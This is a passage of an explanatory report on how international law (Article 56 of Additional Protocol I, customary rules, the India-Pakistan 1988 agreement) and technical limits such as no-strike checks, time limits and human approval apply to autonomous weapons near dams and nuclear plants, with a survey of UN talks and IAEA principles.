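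To show that a drone had mistaken a transformer for a radar, its owner might have to reveal what the drone's software looks for, which would help the enemy hide from such drones or fool them. Armies would be reluctant to reveal this during a war, when they most need to be believed.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which governments would share information about the military AI systems they deploy. It is modelled on the Cold War agreement that helped American and Soviet ships avoid dangerous encounters at sea. A warning that a type of drone sometimes misidentifies industrial equipment would be far more convincing before a power station was hit than after. But sharing information helps only if governments do it in time. Although India and Pakistan had a military hotline in March 2022, India reportedly did not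 use it on the night its missile landed in Pakistan.

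## Laws and technical limits meant to prevent such strikes

Hotlines and incident agreements are useful mainly after a weapon has hit something. The main law against the strikes themselves is Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions' rules for wars between states. Diplomats wrote it when the most likely attacker was a crewed bomber. Applying it requires someone to judge what an attack could release and who would suffer, and an autonomous weapon leaves little room for that judgement after launch. Armies can partly compensate by limiting what the weapon may attack, where and when.

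### Article 56, clause by clause

Article 56 protects "works or installations containing dangerous forces", and lists only dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. An army must not attack them, even when they are military targets, if the attack may release the water or radioactive material and so cause "severe losses" among civilians. The ban extends to other military targets at or near the site, such as an ammunition store beside a reactor.

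Under the ordinary rule of proportionality, a commander may attack if the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the military gain. But Michael Schmitt, a law professor, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Dams* (2022) that no military gain can justify an attack that Article 56 forbids. The ban also applies at a lower level of risk, since a release only has to be objectively foreseeable, not probable.

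Protection ends if the site gives military operations "regular, significant and direct support" and an attack is the only feasible way to stop it. Two kinds of site have a further condition:

- A dam or dyke must be in use for something other than its normal function. The usual example is a road along the top that has become an essential route for troops.
- A nuclear power station must be giving the support by supplying electricity.

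Even then, the attacker must take all practical precautions against a release.

These conditions are vague. Most power stations feed a grid that serves both hospitals and army bases, and lawyers can argue either way about whether that is "direct" support. According to Schmitt, the official commentary treats the terms as common sense, to be read in good faith. Enemies at war are unlikely to agree on what good faith requires.

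The remaining clauses forbid reprisals against these sites and require governments to try to keep military targets away from them. A government may still station guards and air defences there, and the enemy may not attack them as long as they only protect the site. Anti-aircraft guns at a dam may fire at aircraft coming to attack it, but not at aircraft passing overhead on the way to another target. Crews near Ukraine's nuclear plants can rarely tell where a passing drone is going, and an automatic gun would have the same difficulty.

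Governments may also mark a protected site with three bright orange circles in a row, but an unmarked site has the same protection.

### Gaps in the protection

The list of sites in Article 56 is deliberately short. Several governments tried and failed to add others, such as oil stores. The article therefore doesn't cover uranium enrichment plants, research reactors or chemical works. It also doesn't cover nuclear weapon stores, missile launchers, bombers or warning radars.

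Chernobyl is a doubtful case because it has generated no electricity since 2000. Drones have damaged the shelter over its ruined reactor and the central fuel store in the exclusion zone, but on a literal reading neither is part of a "nuclear electrical generating station".

Schmitt points out that only harm to people triggers the ban, not damage to property. This test works well enough for dams, because a flood can drown thousands. A radioactive release from spent fuel might mainly cause a huge evacuation and extra cancers decades later, and it is unclear whether these count as "severe losses".

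Another gap concerns distant electrical equipment. A substation 50 kilometres from a reactor is hardly "in the vicinity", though losing it could leave the plant dependent on diesel generators. The ordinary rules offer some help, since the ICRC holds that attackers must count indirect harm they could reasonably foresee, which should include a power cut at a reactor. But a commander can foresee this only if somebody has found out which lines supply the plant.

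The article also covers only attacks on an adversary, so it did not stop Ukraine from breaching its own Kozarovychi dam in 2022.

An accidental strike would rarely be a war crime under the protocol. The most serious category of violation, a "grave breach", requires a person to act wilfully and to know that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm. An officer whose drone misidentified a plant's transformer as a radar would not normally meet that test. The threat of prosecution therefore deters deliberate strikes more than it encourages armies to be careful with their software.

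### Which wars it covers

A state has to obey Article 56 only if it has joined the protocol, and only against an enemy that has joined too. More than 170 states have joined, but several governments that have fought near nuclear sites have not.

| Conflict | Does Article 56 apply? | What else applies |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine | Yes, both have joined | Customary law |
| United States or Israel against Iran | No, none of the three has joined | Customary law |
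| India and Pakistan | No, neither has joined | Customary law and their 1988 agreement |
| United States and China | No, only China has joined | Customary law |
| Sudan's civil war | No, it covers wars between states | Article 15 of Additional Protocol II, if the rebels hold enough territory |

Article 15 applies the basic ban to civil wars without the exceptions, so its wording is stricter. But it doesn't mention other military targets nearby, and it would not cover the drone strikes on transformers at Sudan's Merowe dam, because they did not risk causing a flood.

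Britain and France are members but declared in reservations that they could not promise absolute protection to sites that help an enemy's war effort. Britain added that it would attack such a site directly only with approval from a high level of command. A weapon that chose a dam as a target by itself could not meet that condition.

The United States has long opposed Article 56. In 1987 Michael Matheson, then a State Department lawyer, explained that American forces might need to destroy parts of an enemy's electricity grid, including a nuclear or hydroelectric station. The United States also denies that the article reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

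The customary rule is weaker. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Works and Installations Containing Dangerous Forces (Rule 42)*, conclude from government practice that an army attacking a dam, dyke or nuclear power station must take "particular care" to avoid releasing dangerous forces and causing severe civilian losses. If the site is a military target, a careful and proportionate attack remains lawful. This standard applied to American and Israeli forces near Bushehr.

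An agreement that India and Pakistan signed in December 1988 bars each from taking action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. It fills several gaps in Article 56 by covering enrichment plants, research reactors and stores of radioactive material as well as power stations. The two governments exchange lists with the location of each site every January, and did so in 2026, eight months after their air forces had bombed each other's territory.

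An army could load the coordinates from those lists straight into the targeting software of its autonomous weapons, as places to avoid. But the lists are secret, so outsiders can't check whether they are complete, and a government has reasons to leave out a site connected with its weapons. The agreement also covers only action "aimed at" causing damage, so it doesn't apply to a stray drone.

### The military case for restraint

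Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, argues in *A Case for Military Proportionality* (2025), written for the US Army War College, that armies should spare nuclear plants out of self-interest because a radioactive release can contaminate ground the attacker needs to cross and fill the roads with evacuees. It can also split an alliance. In a 2022 war game, US allies that had joined the protocol regarded Russian strikes on reactors as a war crime and wanted a strong response, while the United States did not.

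Sokolski says bombs in the 1970s were so inaccurate that an air force had to destroy a plant to disable it. Precision weapons have changed this, and he says Russia has shown in Ukraine that an army can shut down a plant by attacking its electricity supply, without causing a radioactive release. Yet American legal guidance still leaves the decision largely to the commander. Sokolski wants the Pentagon to publish more of its thinking, report to Congress and train officers to consider alternatives to destruction.

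His argument is persuasive about the harm a release would cause, but less so about the safety of disabling a plant. Zaporizhzhia has been shut down for so long that it can survive power cuts much more easily than a working plant could. Commanders who believe they can disable a reactor safely may also become more willing to try.

Sokolski and Schmitt differ over how much freedom a commander should have. Schmitt sets out current law, under which a dam can be a military target. Sokolski calls a Lieber Institute defence of an American strike on a Syrian dam logical, but fears that its reasoning could justify almost any attack. A stricter rule, such as "never attack this site", is also easier to program into an autonomous weapon because it needs no estimate of military gain.

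### Whether a machine can make these judgements

To apply Article 56 in full, an attacker has to know what an object is, whether hitting it might cause a release, who would be harmed, and whether an exception applies. Software can help identify the object. Whether a strike might cause a release depends on the size of the weapon and the state of the plant, and who would be harmed depends on where people live and whether they can leave. Deciding whether an exception applies requires a view of the whole campaign, because somebody must judge whether an attack is the only feasible way to end the enemy's use of the site.

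The ICRC argues that people must make all such legal judgements themselves, before they activate the weapon, because nobody intervenes afterwards. The user has to be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. That is possible only within tight limits, so the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, and only where no civilians are present. It would also limit where and for how long the weapons operate, and how many strikes they make.

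Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, thinks part of the legal duty cannot be finished by then. Article 57 of the protocol tells attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and has no special protection. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides this duty into four parts:

- gathering information
- assessing how reliable the information is
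- deciding what the object is in law
- establishing which particular object the weapon will attack

A commander who sends a drone to find fuel tanks does not know at launch which tank it will hit. According to Sari, the duty to verify a target applies to the actual tank, so it continues until the drone has found it. Civilian harm can't be weighed before then either, because nobody can estimate the harm from hitting an unknown tank. If the tank turns out to be at a nuclear plant, a commander who approved only "fuel tanks" in general has verified very little about the target.

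The ICRC's view has a problem if the duty to verify targets continues after launch and nobody is in contact with the weapon, because either the machine then carries out part of that duty or nobody does. The ICRC would answer that little is left to verify if the limits on the weapon are tight enough to make every possible strike lawful. That is convincing for attacks on ships in an empty stretch of sea, where almost anything matching the target profile is a warship, but much less so for attacks on tanks and transformers across an industrial region.

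The exceptions in Article 56 permit attacks but never require them, so an army can program its autonomous weapons to ignore the exceptions and never attack a listed dam or nuclear plant. For large fixed sites, this avoids the hardest judgements, because the software then has to detect when the weapon is near a protected site, which depends more on position and mapping than on law. If an exception did apply, commanders could still decide to use a weapon under direct human control.

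The orange circles might help with recognition, because engineers could train a classifier to detect their simple shape and colour. But they don't help a weapon whose software hasn't been trained to detect them, and a thermal camera may not show paint at all. Smoke, snow or a poor viewing angle could hide the circles from any camera. An enemy might also paint them on an ammunition depot. The protocol forbids this deception, but an army that had suffered from it might switch off this detection in its weapons.

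### Limits on the weapon

Each of the limits below stops some mistakes and misses others. Much depends on whether it needs a signal that the enemy can jam.

| Limit | Mistake it can stop | Signal it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-strike check within a set radius | Attacking an object at a listed site | Usually satellite navigation | Wrong position or missing entry |
| Permitted area | Searching places nobody has examined | Usually satellite navigation | Wrong position |
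| Time limit | Attacking after the situation has changed | None | Early mistakes |
| Permitted target types | Attacking civilian equipment | None | Misidentification, and radars with a nuclear role |
| Human approval | Misread objects, if the reviewer can see them | Radio or fibre link | Lost link, haste or poor information |
| Holding fire when the link is lost | Attacks nobody can cancel | None | Commanders may switch it off |

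An automatic no-strike check requires an army to load its no-strike list, a database of places that must not be attacked, onto the weapon. Before an attack, the weapon's software measures the distance from the target to each listed site and blocks the attack if any site is within a set radius. This would protect a listed plant even if a classifier mistook its equipment for a radar. It would not protect a site that is missing from the list or listed with the wrong coordinates.

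The check is also only as accurate as the weapon's estimate of its own position. A drone that loses satellite navigation and flies two degrees off course will be 2 kilometres to one side of its intended path after about 57 kilometres. It could then be over a nuclear plant while its software places it on the edge of a 2-kilometre exclusion circle. Engineers could make the circle grow with the expected error, from a radius of 2 kilometres to 5.5 kilometres after 100 kilometres of flight, which would increase the closed area from about 13 to 95 square kilometres.

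Spoofing defeats this remedy, because the drone doesn't detect that its position is wrong and so doesn't widen the circle. A second method of navigation, such as a camera that compares the ground with stored images, can expose the false signal. If the two positions differ, the safe response is to hold fire. But cloud or snow can leave the drone without a usable picture.

Commanders reasonably object that an enemy can shelter launchers inside large exclusion circles. Russia already keeps troops at the Zaporizhzhia plant. One compromise is to bar autonomous weapons from the circle and leave any attack there to people, who would still have to obey Article 56.

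Power lines are harder to protect. A strip reaching 1 kilometre on each side of a 100-kilometre line covers 200 square kilometres, and a plant may depend on several lines. Armies are unlikely to accept such large protected areas near a front, especially if they are attacking the enemy's grid.

People can also override a no-strike list. Sokolski cites a New York Times report that a special operations unit called Task Force 9 bombed the Tabqa dam in Syria in 2017, although the dam was on an American no-strike list. Attacking it required top-level approval, but the unit treated the situation as an emergency. US Central Command said only the dam's towers had been hit. A software lock could slow such an override and record who ordered it, but an army will almost certainly keep a way to unlock it.

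With a permitted area, an officer instead draws a boundary, and the weapon may attack only inside it. This protects unlisted sites outside the boundary. A small area is also easier to inspect and contains fewer harmless objects that the software could mistake for targets. In a hypothetical case with 10 such objects per square kilometre and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, searching a square 10 kilometres on each side would produce one wrong attack on average, and searching a square 30 kilometres on each side would produce nine. Any error in the weapon's position shifts the boundary, as it does the exclusion circle.

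A time limit on a drone's search is one of the more dependable safeguards because the drone's onboard clock keeps running under jamming. The limit matters most for moving objects, since more of them enter the search area as time passes. If 50 lorries an hour enter the area and the software mistakes 1 in 1,000 of them for a target, a half-hour search would add 0.025 wrong attacks on average, and a ten-hour search would add 0.5. The limit cannot prevent a mistake in the first minute, and a drone that runs out of time still has to come down somewhere. If nobody can supervise a weapon, the ICRC wants it to destroy or disable itself, with a backup in case the first mechanism fails.

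Limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature would stop them from searching for fuel tanks, transformers and ordinary lorries. Most of the damage at nuclear plants and dams has been to everyday industrial equipment, so this may be the most useful single limit for those sites. It would protect much less against nuclear escalation, because warning radars and launchers for nuclear missiles are military by nature and an autonomous weapon could attack them within the ICRC's rules. Armies would have to add nuclear forces to their no-strike lists separately, and they could not list a mobile launcher by a fixed location.

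A human reviewer can catch a mistake that the software missed if the reviewer has information separate from the software's output. Seeing the distance to the nearest nuclear plant would help the reviewer more than rechecking the software's "radar" label on a target. Approval also requires a working communications link to the weapon at the moment of attack, and jamming can break that link.

A remotely controlled weapon needs a rule for what to do when the link to its operator fails. It can carry on, return, circle until contact resumes, or disable itself. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy barred drones that relied on an operator to choose their targets from choosing targets themselves after losing contact. This stops a remotely controlled weapon from becoming autonomous by accident. But if jamming breaks the link on 60 of every 100 flights, a commander who follows this rule needs two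 and a half times as many drones to get the same number through. Commanders will be most tempted to switch the rule off where jamming is heaviest, as it is around some of Ukraine's nuclear sites.

Combining several limits gives less protection if the same jamming can disable them all. Suppose, with invented figures, that a no-strike check and a human reviewer each miss 10 per cent of mistaken attacks on a plant. If they fail independently, 1 per cent get past both. Now suppose jamming disables both on 30 per cent of flights and the weapon attacks anyway. The share that gets through is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 31 per cent. If the weapon held fire whenever it lost the signal that either the check or the reviewer depends on, the share would fall to 0.7 per cent. A spoofed signal that looked genuine would still get past that rule.

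No public test shows how well any army's technical limits work under jamming. It is also not publicly known whether the drone that killed three people in the city of Zaporizhzhia carried a no-strike list.

### The UN talks and American policy

The UN negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At a review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, the treaty's members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

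Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block the rest. Some formal meetings were also cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

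Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty is still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because after more than ten years of discussion governments have agreed to produce a text but have not agreed to make it legally binding.

The experts can start from the elements of a possible instrument on which they reached consensus before the conference, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. But references to predictability and reliability had already been removed from that text. The omission is serious for dams and nuclear plants, because a commander who can't predict what a drone will attack can't tell whether it will violate Article 56.

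Supporters of a treaty say that existing law was not written for weapons whose users do not know what the weapons will hit, and that governments disagree about what that law requires. The ICRC adds that bans have worked best when they came before a weapon was in use, as with blinding lasers. Russia and the United States answer that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, and the United States also argues that autonomy can reduce civilian harm. A practical objection is that a drone's owner could remove its limits with a software update hours after inspectors approved them.

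Software updates make a treaty hard to verify, but it could still be useful. Investigators read the software of the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia. If there had been an agreed rule on permitted targets, they could have used that evidence to show a violation.

Opponents have no veto outside the UN convention. In October 2026, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee to call for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews. A milder resolution had won 166 votes in December 2024. Assembly votes are not binding, but supporters could negotiate their own treaty outside the convention, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997.

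Such a treaty would at first bind mainly the countries that already agree with it, though some of those could still matter. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, relaying the Guardian, lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, even though its forces have tested autonomous weapons. Members could also leave the treaty if they felt threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine ban because they fear a Russian attack.

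American policy allows autonomous weapons with conditions. The Pentagon's current directive, issued in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the Pentagon can waive the review for urgent military needs. The directive also calls for limits on operating time and area, similar to those the ICRC recommends. A later administration can rewrite the directive without other countries' consent.

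### Agreements on nuclear weapons and nuclear sites

In the best-known agreement on AI and nuclear weapons, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use such weapons. The two governments announced this in separate summaries of their meeting, without defining terms or providing for inspections. Neither had to give up much, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine make that decision.

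In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader pledge to keep human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, which should include handling attack warnings.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. More than 110 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Supporters fear that faulty software could mislead leaders who have only minutes to decide. The resolution changes little without the consent of nuclear-armed governments, which have a reason to resist outside rules on systems they keep secret.

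The IAEA's approach to power plants is more practical. In March 2022 Grossi set out seven "pillars" for keeping a nuclear site safe in a war:

1. The buildings, fuel pools and waste stores stay physically intact.
2. Safety and security equipment works at all times.
3. Staff can do their jobs and make decisions without undue pressure.
4. The site has a secure supply of electricity from the grid.
5. Supplies and transport can reach it.
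6. Radiation monitoring and emergency services work.
7. Staff can communicate reliably with the regulator and others.

Unlike Article 56, the fourth pillar directly covers off-site power. The third and sixth deal with the kind of harm drones have done to workers and the fire station around Zaporizhzhia. In May 2023 Grossi added five principles for that plant, including that nobody should attack it, fire from it or use it to store heavy weapons. Neither Russia nor Ukraine signed them. The pillars and principles are standards for judging conduct, and the IAEA cannot enforce them.

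Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can report damage at nuclear plants, and the agency's negotiators can arrange local ceasefires for repairs to power lines. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have accepted these truces, probably because each covers a small area for a short time. Supporters of wider protection want a lasting protected zone around the Zaporizhzhia plant, but each side suspects the other would use it for cover.

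A truce also requires armies to be able to stop their own weapons. An autonomous drone with no antenna could keep searching for targets after the truce began, unless someone had set a short enough time limit before launch.
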